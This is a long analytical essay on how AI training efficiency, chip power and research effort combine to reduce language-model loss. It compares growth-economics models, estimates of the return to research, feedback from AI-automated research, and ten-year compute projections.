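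Byrnes tests his account on the roughly 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, which he breaks down into hardware, algorithms, software and text. He gets the factor of six for cheaper hardware by extending a general trend of 30% a year over seven years. The records of the two runs give a different breakdown. OpenAI used 32 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, while Andrej Karpathy used eight for three hours at about $3 per chip-hour. The price per chip-hour therefore fell 2.6-fold, and the number of chip-hours fell 224-fold.

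The second factor includes faster chips as well as better software and text, so we can't tell from the records how much each contributed. Byrnes notes that newer GPUs probably suit Transformers better than their peak speed per dollar suggests. If so, hardware should be credited with more than a factor of six, and the other categories with less.

Several commenters agreed that there is a ceiling but disputed how high it is. The critic who collected the utilisation figures thought optimisations had contributed a gain of about twofold, whereas an earlier version of the essay allowed for 20-fold. Another doubted even a tenfold gain, because OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on Google chips known for high utilisation. Others objected to separating hardware gains from software gains. They argued that the gain belongs to both, because engineers must rewrite software to use a new chip's features, and 8-bit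 software is of little use on a chip without 8-bit circuits.

One commenter pointed to a public contest to train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Doubling the number of records cut the training time by about 43% early in the contest and about 31% later. Contestants also changed the training algorithm, so the contest doesn't test optimisations alone, but the slowdown fits Byrnes's view that gains on a fixed task become harder to find.

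The critic also objected that Byrnes underestimated learning algorithms. DeepMind's Gopher family matched two later families on a test of everyday reasoning with about a tenth of the compute, and its paper described no obvious algorithm that would explain this. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training text included far more books. The comparison cannot separate the effect of algorithms from that of the training text.

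### Growth in chips and power

Lu assumes constant power, which is far from current practice. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy the H100. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips.

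A 2.5-fold annual increase is 1.32 doublings a year. If better chips provide 0.42 doublings, the power that each quarter's new chips need must be growing by the other 0.90, or almost 1.9-fold a year. Epoch AI's figures for Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, show the same pattern over a shorter period. The computing power Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of chips rose by 65%.

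The largest data centres are growing faster. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose from 80,000 H100 equivalents to 300,000 by June 2025 and has risen further since. That is 1.7 doublings a year, about 1.3 of which would have to come from using more power. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

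AI's total power use is already large. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the power use of the world's AI chips at more than 10 gigawatts, about twice that of New York City. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* described the total as tens of gigawatts.

Growing power has a much larger effect on the loss curve than better chips do. If efficiency grows by 0.42 doublings a year (γ = 0.42) and power stays constant, Lu's restated equation gives 11.3 years to halve excess loss at κ = 0.154. If power also grows by 0.90 doublings a year, the time falls to 4.8 years. At κ = 0.063, the same growth in power cuts the time from 34 years to 12.

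Over those 4.8 years, power demand would rise 20-fold, taking a site like Colossus from 300 megawatts to about 6 gigawatts. Pilz and colleagues project 9 gigawatts for the leading machine in 2030 if past trends continue, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. They consider power the main obstacle to further growth and suggest that developers may spread a training run over several sites. That would avoid a single enormous grid connection but wouldn't reduce the chips' total electricity use.

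## Efficiency as a product of research effort

Every doubling rate so far has been extrapolated from past trends, so forecasters can't use it to predict what would happen if developers stopped hiring or ran short of compute for experiments. They can do this with a formula from growth economics, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to relate technological progress to research effort. Several recent papers apply it to AI. The formula implies that efficiency can keep doubling at a steady rate only if research effort grows steadily.

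### The research-production law

The formula is

dA/dt = θ·R^λ·A^(1−φ),

where A is efficiency, R is research input and θ is a constant. (Some papers write φ for the whole exponent of A.) The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, allows for teams that work in parallel and duplicate one another's results. At λ = 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 41% faster. The exponent φ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, θ·R^λ·A^(−φ), so at φ = 1 each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort can produce.

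To solve the equation, multiply both sides by φ·A^(φ−1). The left side becomes the derivative of A^φ, and integrating gives

A(t)^φ = A₀^φ + φθ·∫₀ᵗ R(s)^λ ds.

Research therefore accumulates much as compute does in Lu's equation. If φ is above zero and R grows exponentially at the rate g, the integral equals R₀^λ·(e^(λgt) − 1)/(λg). After enough time the exponential outweighs everything else, and A grows at the rate

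λg/φ.

The ratio λ/φ is the return to research, r. If research input doubles ρ times a year, γ settles at r·ρ.

If R stays constant, the integral is R^λ·t. A^φ then grows linearly with time, so A grows as t^(1/φ). Each doubling of A takes 2^φ times as long as the one before.

The next table shows the five years after developers freeze their research input, assuming efficiency is doubling 1.43 times a year (Ho's 2024 estimate) at the time of the freeze.

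| φ | Efficiency gain after five years | Doublings | Doublings a year at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 142× | 7.2 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 12× | 3.6 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 6× | 2.6 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 3.3× | 1.7 | 0.13 |

The doublings continue at the old pace only at φ = 0, where ideas don't get harder to find. With a return of 1, developers would have to increase research input 142-fold in five years to keep up that pace, so a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would need 142,000. With a return of 2, it would need about 12,000.

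### Estimates of the return to research

Ideas seem to get harder to find. A 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research. For AI, most analysts estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input, because this ratio settles at r when both growth rates are steady.

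Tadepalli (2026) makes such an estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and compares it with earlier ones by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, by Davidson and Houlden, by Eth and Davidson, and by Ho and Whitfill.

| Study | Field | Return r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
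| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several fields | not given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | AI models, mainly at use | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of these ranges include 1, an important threshold once AI does the research. They are wide mainly because nobody knows γ well. Tadepalli measures research input by the staff of AI laboratories, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing Ho's 1.43 by this figure gives r = 1.15. The tenfold yearly gain that Epoch AI considers most likely in its review would give 2.7, and the 0.65 doublings a year from the September 2026 experiment on text and recipes would give 0.52. These values are rough because the efficiency estimates and staff figures cover different years.

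Gains that come only from larger training runs also inflate the estimated return, r. If half of Ho's rate came from growing compute, as in the earlier illustration, research produced only about 0.72 doublings a year and r falls to 0.58. Epoch AI points out that analyses of AI-driven research have mostly ignored this effect, and that some have also used estimates of software progress that are too low. The two errors work in opposite directions, and their net effect is unclear.

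Hiring has also been uneven. After a sudden expansion, efficiency takes time to reach its new growth rate, so dividing efficiency growth by growth in research effort too early underestimates the return to that effort.

Even a precise value of r would not fully determine the forecast, because only the ratio of λ to φ can be estimated from steady growth. A return of 1.15 is equally consistent with λ = 1 and φ = 0.87 or with λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.43. Both pairs predict the same γ as long as research input keeps growing at its historical rate. If developers held research input constant, efficiency would rise 7-fold over the next five years with the first pair and 14-fold with the second.

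### Researchers or experiments

Laboratories also need compute to test ideas, and there is no agreement on how much of R this compute represents. Cunningham and colleagues define the growth of R as an average of the growth rates of staff, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI assistants, weighted by developers' spending on each. If developers minimise their costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which R rises when that input rises by 1%.

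Whether the return exceeds 1 can depend on which inputs are counted. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, and another that the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If staff get a weight of one third and compute gets the rest, research input doubles 1.56 times a year, and Ho's rate implies a return of 0.92, compared with 1.15 for staff alone. Cunningham and colleagues don't know the actual shares, so they assume that research input and efficiency both triple each year, which makes the return exactly 1.

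A weighted average describes past growth, but if one input stops growing, further growth depends on whether developers can replace it with the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ, from 27 yearly records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. σ is the percentage by which a firm raises its ratio of compute to staff when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for fixed compute, for example by designing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps R, however many researchers a laboratory has.

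Their estimate of σ was 2.58 when they counted raw compute. It fell to −0.10 when they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, and measured research compute in units of one frontier training run. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

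Both results come from the same price history, but they measure compute differently. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and firms spent a larger share of their money on it, as they would if compute could replace staff. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. By this measure, firms spent a larger share on the input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that staff could not replace it.

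The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every firm in every year. As they acknowledge, this assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which probably explains much of its close fit. The figure of one third is itself doubtful. It comes from a report on OpenAI's spending in 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. The two sources probably define research and training differently. A constant error in the share wouldn't bias the estimates of σ, but a share that changed over time could distort both.

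Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked at individual discoveries instead. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used in the experiments in each original paper. The Transformer experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight GPUs. Nine of the 36 innovations required almost no compute, mostly because they rearranged a calculation without changing its result, though some of these needed many chips for a short test.

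Among the other innovations, compute per paper grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.4. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips don't explain the increase. The increase could mean that ideas were getting harder to find, or that researchers ran larger experiments because they could afford them.

Barnett also asked which innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. They could have developed about half with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and a similar share with only eight H100 chips. He concludes that such limits alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His count leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the research behind each innovation used more compute than the paper reports, but researchers with less compute would also have used it more carefully.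 Half of the innovations may also account for much more or less than half of the efficiency gain, since Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain to two changes.

If the past trend continued to 2028, the typical innovation that needs substantial compute would take 10²⁴ operations, more than it took to train Chinchilla. Developers would then need to expand experimental compute just to keep testing ideas at the same rate. γ would then depend on the supply of chips in two ways, because chips would limit both the research and the training runs that use its results.

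### Investment, hardware and software in one model

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, applies the research law to hardware and software separately and measures research input in dollars. This avoids the dispute over researchers and compute, at the cost of hiding any shortage of one or the other. If H is the number of operations a year that a dollar's worth of new chips can perform, and S is the number of effective operations that each physical operation is worth, their growth rates are

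(dH/dt)/H = θ_H·H^(−φ_H)·I_H^(λ_H) and (dS/dt)/S = θ_S·S^(−φ_S)·I_S^(λ_S),

where I_H and I_S are spending on hardware and software research. Both are the earlier law divided by A.

A third kind of spending, I_q, buys chips. Effective compute C then changes according to

dC/dt = C·(dS/dt)/S − δ·C + I_q·H·S.

Better software immediately improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only the chips developers buy afterwards. The middle term removes chips that fail or become obsolete, at a rate δ of about 30% a year. If developers stopped buying chips, software progress at Ho's rate would still make effective compute grow at a continuous rate of 0.99 − 0.30 = 0.69 a year, doubling it annually. If software improved at only 0.31 doublings a year, as the methods in the September 2026 experiment did, effective compute would instead shrink by about 8% a year.

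*GATE* also slows progress near physical limits by multiplying each growth rate by the share of possible doublings that remain. This has little effect at first, but after half the doublings the rate is half what the research law alone would give. With the earlier estimate of 7.7 remaining doublings in energy efficiency and an initial rate of 0.42 doublings a year, 2.8 doublings would remain after 18 years. At a constant rate, all of them would be used by then and progress would stop suddenly.

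In the model, more effective compute lets AI perform more of the economy's work, which raises output and allows more spending on chips and research. Investment isn't fixed in advance, because a hypothetical planner divides the money to maximise the long-term value of consumption. Rapid expansion costs disproportionately more, partly because a chip factory takes roughly two years to build.

Research spending can't outgrow the wider economy for ever. If spending eventually grew by only 3% a year, in line with an ordinary economy, a return of 1 would mean that efficiency doubled every 23 years. Faster doublings would then require AI to speed up the economy or to do the research itself.

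### When AI does some of the research

AI can add to research input without any growth in staff. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency increases research input by s%, because better models do more of the work. If all other sources of research grow at the rate g, total input grows at g + s·g_A, where g_A is the growth rate of efficiency. In the long run g_A is r times that total, so

g_A = r·g/(1 − r·s).

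The product r·s measures the strength of the feedback. When it is below 1, AI raises the growth rate, but efficiency still depends on growth in other inputs. If those inputs stay constant, efficiency grows as t^(1/(φ(1−rs))), so its growth slows less quickly than without AI. When r·s is exactly 1, efficiency keeps doubling at a steady rate even if other inputs stay constant, and when it is above 1, the doublings speed up.

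Cunningham and colleagues estimate the factors in this product using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. They estimate that doubling training efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. From engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, they estimate that each point has made AI research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency increases research input about 1.5-fold. For progress to keep accelerating on its own, doubling efficiency would have to double research input, which would require a productivity gain of about 15% per point.

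They conclude that AI research is not yet self-sustaining, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger. Feedback below the threshold can still have a large effect on γ. With their figures, r·s is about 0.59, so the formula gives a long-run growth rate 2.4 times what it would be without AI's contribution. If each point added only 5%, the multiplier would be 1.5, and at 12% it would be 4.5. A modest error in this percentage, which is based on workers' own reports, can therefore triple the forecast.

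Reported productivity gains vary widely. Surveyed technical workers put theirs at 1.4- to 2-fold, while a figure from Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos Preview is about fourfold. Neither directly measures how much research input rises with each gain in capability. In a note by two of the paper's authors, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calls this the most uncertain link. The two don't think the evidence for any bottleneck is strong enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

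If AI could replace researchers completely, the feedback would be much stronger, because doubling efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If researchers can also make up for a fixed supply of experimental compute, s is 1 and progress accelerates when r is above 1. If researchers and compute contribute fixed shares, with researchers accounting for a third, s is a third and progress accelerates only when r is above 3. If the two are complements, s eventually falls to zero and efficiency grows as t^(1/φ) again. One of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ implies that researchers and compute are substitutes, and the other implies that they are complements.

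The number of AI researchers a chip can run depends on the compute needed to run a model, not to train it, so Tadepalli relies mainly on the falling cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score. He also separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform. Progress in only one of them can't sustain acceleration, because efficiency gains allow more copies of a model but don't help with tasks the model can't do, while automating more tasks spreads the same chips over more work.

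Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. If research tasks have the same spread of lengths as METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. By this measure, capability is probably growing fast enough. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of his simulations, and progress accelerates in 49% of them, though he warns against reading 49% as a probability. His simulations leave out shortages of compute for experiments or training, so they can't be used to answer the objection from Whitfill and Wu's second estimate.

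*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates full automation of software research and 5% automation in the rest of the economy. In the simulation, output becomes infinite within six years. This result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The assumption of full automation largely explains why the result is more dramatic than that of Cunningham and colleagues, who start from the partial help that engineers report today.

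Developers are rapidly increasing their use of AI in research. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently doubled about every month. An input that doubles 12 times a year but makes up 1% of research spending adds only 0.12 doublings a year to R. At 10% of spending, it would add 1.2, about as much as the growth in staff. Such growth can't last long, because an input that starts at 1% of a fixed budget would take up the whole budget in fewer than seven doublings.

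### Limits to working in parallel

The research law assumes that doubling R always multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, even when a laboratory already has millions of AI researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues this is implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they must find, install and test one improvement before they can build on it.

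AI research also has steps that must happen in sequence. More chips allow more experiments at once, but each training run contains calculations that must wait for earlier ones. If every round of improvement ended with a three-week test, and each round depended on the last, a laboratory could complete about 17 rounds a year. At that pace, doubling efficiency 1.43 times a year would require a 6% gain from each round, and doubling it ten times a year would require 50%. To go faster, the laboratory would need larger gains per round or shorter tests, and adding researchers might not provide either.

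Researchers must also divide the work, avoid repeating it, and combine their results. This may be easier for AI systems than for people, since copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time improvement from this, but copies of one model also share its biases and may pursue the same mistaken ideas.

He adds a ceiling to the research law. Effective research input is the smaller of total input and the amount that current tools can coordinate. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as total input, the earlier results still hold. If it rises more slowly than total input but faster than the technology itself, automated research still accelerates, though less sharply. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation raises γ to a higher constant level. A return above 1 is therefore not enough to predict acceleration.

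Researchers have barely studied how fast this ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same task, such as reducing the time needed to train a small language model. This would show at what group size extra agents begin to duplicate one another's work. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how far that point can move.

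## One ten-year projection under different assumptions about efficiency

The models so far make different assumptions about what makes efficiency grow, and applying them to the same developer shows how much this matters. Suppose the developer starts with one year's worth of compute, C₀, and keeps its physical resources constant for ten years. Efficiency at first doubles 1.5 times a year, which matches the eight-month halving time Ho and colleagues estimated, and κ is 0.154. Over the ten years, excess loss falls by 80% if efficiency keeps doubling at that rate and by 31% if efficiency never improves.

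### The calculation

Let A(t) be efficiency relative to the start, so that A(0) = 1. The developer adds compute at a rate of A(t) times C₀ a year, which gives

C(t)/C₀ = 1 + ∫₀ᵗ A(s) ds.

Raising this total to the power −κ gives the remaining share of the excess loss.

Without efficiency gains, A stays at 1 and the total is 1 + t. After ten years the developer has 11 times its starting compute, and the excess loss is 11^(−0.154) ≈ 0.69 times its starting value.

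Suppose instead that efficiency follows the research-production law, with constant research effort and φ = 1. Efficiency then rises by the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. Its initial growth rate is 1.5·ln 2, or 1.04 a year, so A(t) = 1 + 1.04t and

C(t)/C₀ = 1 + t + 0.52t².

After ten years this comes to 1 + 10 + 52 = 63.

The doubling rate could also fade with time. If it halves every three years, γ(t) = 1.5·2^(−t/3), and the number of doublings completed by time t is

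6.49·(1 − 2^(−t/3)).

A(t) is 2 raised to this power. The integral has no simple formula, but numerical integration gives a total of 44 after five years and 246 after ten.

Finally, if γ stays at 1.5, the bracket in Lu's relative-loss equation gives 174 after five years and about 31,500 after ten.

The table adds a case with constant research effort and a lower φ of 0.32, the default for software in *GATE*.

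| Assumption | Compute after 5 years (multiples of C₀) | Compute after 10 years (multiples of C₀) | Efficiency after 10 years | Excess loss after 10 years | Excess loss of a new one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gains | 6 | 11 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Constant effort, φ = 1 | 19 | 63 | 11 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Doubling rate halves every three years | 44 | 246 | 58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Constant effort, φ = 0.32 | 42 | 307 | 97 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
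| Persistent doubling | 174 | 31,500 | 32,768 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The last column covers a developer who trains every model from scratch for one year. It compares a run that starts after ten years with one that starts today, each using the efficiency available on its first day. Under persistent doubling, this developer does as well as one who accumulates compute, because the most recent year supplies most of the total. When efficiency grows slowly, older compute matters much more. With φ = 1, training from scratch leaves 69% of the excess loss instead of 53%.

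### How much the inputs matter

The value of φ is very uncertain. *GATE* obtains 0.32 by dividing a λ of 0.4 by an estimated return to research of 1.25, and allows for about a tenfold range. But its calculation of research productivity uses a λ of 0.14, which would make φ about 0.11. With that value, constant effort would yield about 1,850 times the starting compute after ten years and reduce excess loss to 0.31.

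The starting rate matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues list recent estimates of yearly efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold for small training runs (γ = 0.58) to tenfold for all stages of training (γ = 3.3). If the lower rate persisted, excess loss would fall only to 0.47 in ten years, less progress than in the fading case above. At the higher rate, it would fall to 0.03.

A lower κ reduces the differences between the projections. With κ = 0.093, the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured, excess loss after ten years is 0.80 without efficiency gains, 0.68 with constant effort and φ = 1, 0.60 with a fading rate and 0.38 with persistent doubling. Persistent doubling at this κ gives almost the same result as a fading rate at κ = 0.154.

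### Steady doubling as a special case

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes steady growth from outside the model as the special case of the research law in which both exponents are zero. Research effort then has no effect, and past progress doesn't make further progress harder. In the other special case, AI's contribution to research exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Cunningham and colleagues call this a knife-edge.

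They express the balance as an elasticity, the percentage by which dA/dt rises when efficiency rises by 1%. Steady doubling requires an elasticity of exactly 1, which gives the developer in this example 31,500 times its starting compute after ten years. At 0.9, the multiple is only about 2,220. At 1.1, the formula makes efficiency infinite after 9.6 years. Something outside the formula would prevent that, but the doubling rate can stay constant for a decade only if the two effects cancel almost exactly.

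### Why the first years reveal little

In every case with gains, efficiency starts at the same level and initially grows at the same rate. For small t, total compute is therefore approximately

1 + t + 0.52t² + a·t³/6,

where only a differs between the cases. It is 0 for constant effort with φ = 1, 0.84 for the fading rate and 1.08 for persistent doubling. The last term is small at first but grows with the cube of time, and the higher terms omitted here grow even faster.

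After one year, excess loss is 0.867 of its starting value with constant effort and φ = 1, 0.859 with the fading rate and 0.855 with persistent doubling. For a model that starts at 1.90 nats with a floor of 1.69, the highest and lowest of these differ by only 0.0025 nats, while estimates of the floor differ by more than 0.1 nats. After ten years, the gap between the same two cases is 0.07 nats, nearly 30 times the one-year gap.

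Measuring efficiency directly would separate the cases sooner. After three years, efficiency has risen 4.1-fold with constant effort and φ = 1, 9.5-fold with the fading rate and 22.6-fold with persistent doubling. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for γ runs from 0.84 to 2.67. The average rate since the start falls below this interval after about two years in the constant-effort case, but only after five and a half years in the fading case. Even these times are optimistic, because Ho and colleagues needed models from more than a decade to obtain an interval that wide.

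Efficiency also improves in jumps. Erdil and colleagues describe small, irregular gains in the chess program Stockfish, followed by a large jump in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 46), or about 2.8 doublings of efficiency. In the fading case, efficiency takes almost five years to fall that far behind persistent doubling, so one discovery of this size could hide the slowdown for most of that time.

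Data on research effort may not settle the matter either. Erdil and colleagues argue that a measure of research input should at least predict progress better than a model in which effort has no effect, but they often found no measure that did so with statistical significance. One reason is that analysts must choose between narrow and broad measures. For chess, they could count only the developers of leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software, and in a new field the narrow count often grows much faster.

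### How many doublings a fading rate allows

If the doubling rate starts at γ₀ and halves every h years, the total number of further doublings is

∫₀^∞ γ₀·2^(−s/h) ds = γ₀·h/ln 2.

With γ₀ = 1.5 and h = 3, this is 6.5 doublings, or a 90-fold gain. The developer completes 5.8 of these doublings in the first ten years. Efficiency then levels off and the total grows by at most 90 times C₀ a year, so the developer would need about 360 years to accumulate the compute that persistent doubling supplies in ten years.

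The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rate halves every three years. If it halved every six years instead, the limit would be 13 doublings, and after ten years the developer would have 1,130 times its starting compute and an excess loss of 0.34.

The fading case and the constant-effort case with φ = 0.32 give similar results for a decade, although efficiency has a ceiling only in the fading case. After 20 years, efficiency is 86 times its starting level in the fading case and almost 580 times in the constant-effort case. An analyst with ten years of data could easily fit both and not know which to extrapolate.

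Cunningham and colleagues describe one way efficiency gains can reach a ceiling. Suppose a training run has two necessary steps whose compute costs add up, and researchers can improve only one of them. If the other step uses 10% of the original compute, the total gain can never exceed tenfold. If the efficiency of the improvable step doubles 1.5 times a year, overall efficiency would rise 4.7-fold in two years and 8.8-fold in four. If both steps improved at that rate, the gains would be eightfold and 64-fold. Progress would speed up again only if researchers found a way to improve the remaining step.

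### Gains that depend only on scale

Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest another reason the doublings might stop. An advantage that grows as C^p, where C is a run's compute, stops growing when runs stop getting larger. If all 1.5 doublings had come from such gains, the projection would match the one without gains, and excess loss would fall only to 0.69.

Continuing a single run for ten years would increase its scale elevenfold but would not lower the excess loss further, because the Transformer's scaling exponent already includes its growing advantage over older networks.

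If, more plausibly, only half of the initial rate came from growing runs and the other half persisted, γ would fall to 0.75. After ten years, the developer would have 347 times its starting compute and an excess loss of 0.41. For very small runs of 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better methods may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold in a decade (a γ of about 0.4), compared with 32-fold for Moore's law.

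Constant compute could also slow the discovery of new methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method with a large advantage at scale may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in small experiments. A developer without enough compute for larger tests might discard it.

### Are efficiency doublings required?

Lu argues in the 2026 paper that efficiency doublings are required for continued scaling. To test this, suppose efficiency never improves but the developer doubles its power every year. Total compute is then

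C(t)/C₀ = 1 + (2^t − 1)/ln 2,

which is 46 after five years and about 1,480 after ten. Excess loss falls to 0.33, lower than the 0.43 that fading efficiency achieves at constant power. If efficiency fades while power doubles yearly, excess loss falls to 0.18, slightly below the result for persistent doubling at constant power.

Ten yearly doublings multiply annual power by 1,024, and whether a developer can afford that depends on how much power it uses at the start. Lu estimates in the 2025 paper that training Llama 3 405B would average 3.5 megawatts if spread over a year. 1,024 times that is 3.6 gigawatts, less than half of the 9 gigawatts that Pilz and colleagues project for the leading machine in 2030. Lu's figure implies about one kilowatt per GPU, so the developer would need 3.6 million GPUs, which would cost about $108 billion at $30,000 each.

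A developer that starts with a 300-megawatt site like Colossus would need 307 gigawatts after the same growth, well over half the average electricity consumption of the United States. Even the developer that started at 3.5 megawatts would need about 3.7 terawatts after 20 years, roughly the output of all the world's power stations. Power can therefore double every year for a decade from a small base, but not indefinitely.

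The efficiency growth a developer needs also depends on how fast it wants to progress. With κ = 0.154, halving the excess every five years takes 1/(0.154 × 5), or 1.3, doublings a year from efficiency and power together. Efficiency has to supply all 1.3 if power is constant, but only 0.3 if power doubles yearly. A developer who accepts ever slower progress needs no efficiency gains, since the loss keeps falling without them.

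Lu's thesis therefore depends on an assumption about how fast budgets and power supplies can grow, which the loss equation does not provide. Over several decades, the thesis is hard to dispute if the goal is to keep reducing excess loss by a steady percentage, because power can't keep doubling.

Power and efficiency may also be hard to separate in practice. Forethought discusses a proposal called *AI 2040*, which would increase the largest training runs from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts this would work. If a new method's advantage grows with scale, larger experiments make it easier to notice, even when researchers implement the method badly. The test above, in which power grows 1,024-fold and efficiency stays constant, may therefore understate what a developer with that much power would achieve.

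### The models compared

The models make efficiency depend on different variables and differ in how much compute each gain affects, so different observations would be evidence against each one.

| Model | Efficiency depends on | Each gain multiplies | What stays constant | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu's relative-loss equation | Date | Compute performed after the gain | Power, γ and κ | Measured efficiency per joule doubles more and more slowly |
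| Run-length model of Sevilla and colleagues, basic version | Date on which the run starts | The whole run | Budget and the growth rate of efficiency | Runs longer than 1/g regularly beat later, shorter runs with the same budget and deadline |
| Ho and colleagues' 2024 model | Publication date | The whole run | Yearly efficiency growth and scaling exponents | Controlled experiments find much larger gains at large budgets than at small ones |
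| Gundlach and colleagues' scale-dependent gains | Compute used in the run | The whole run | The methods compared and their exponents | The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs stops growing in larger experiments |
| Research-production law, as used in *GATE* | Accumulated research effort | All compute in use for software, and only new chips for hardware | λ and φ | Efficiency keeps doubling at its old pace for years after research effort stops growing |
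| Fading rate, as calculated here | Date | Compute performed after the gain | Power and the time in which γ halves | Efficiency rises more than 90-fold from its starting level |
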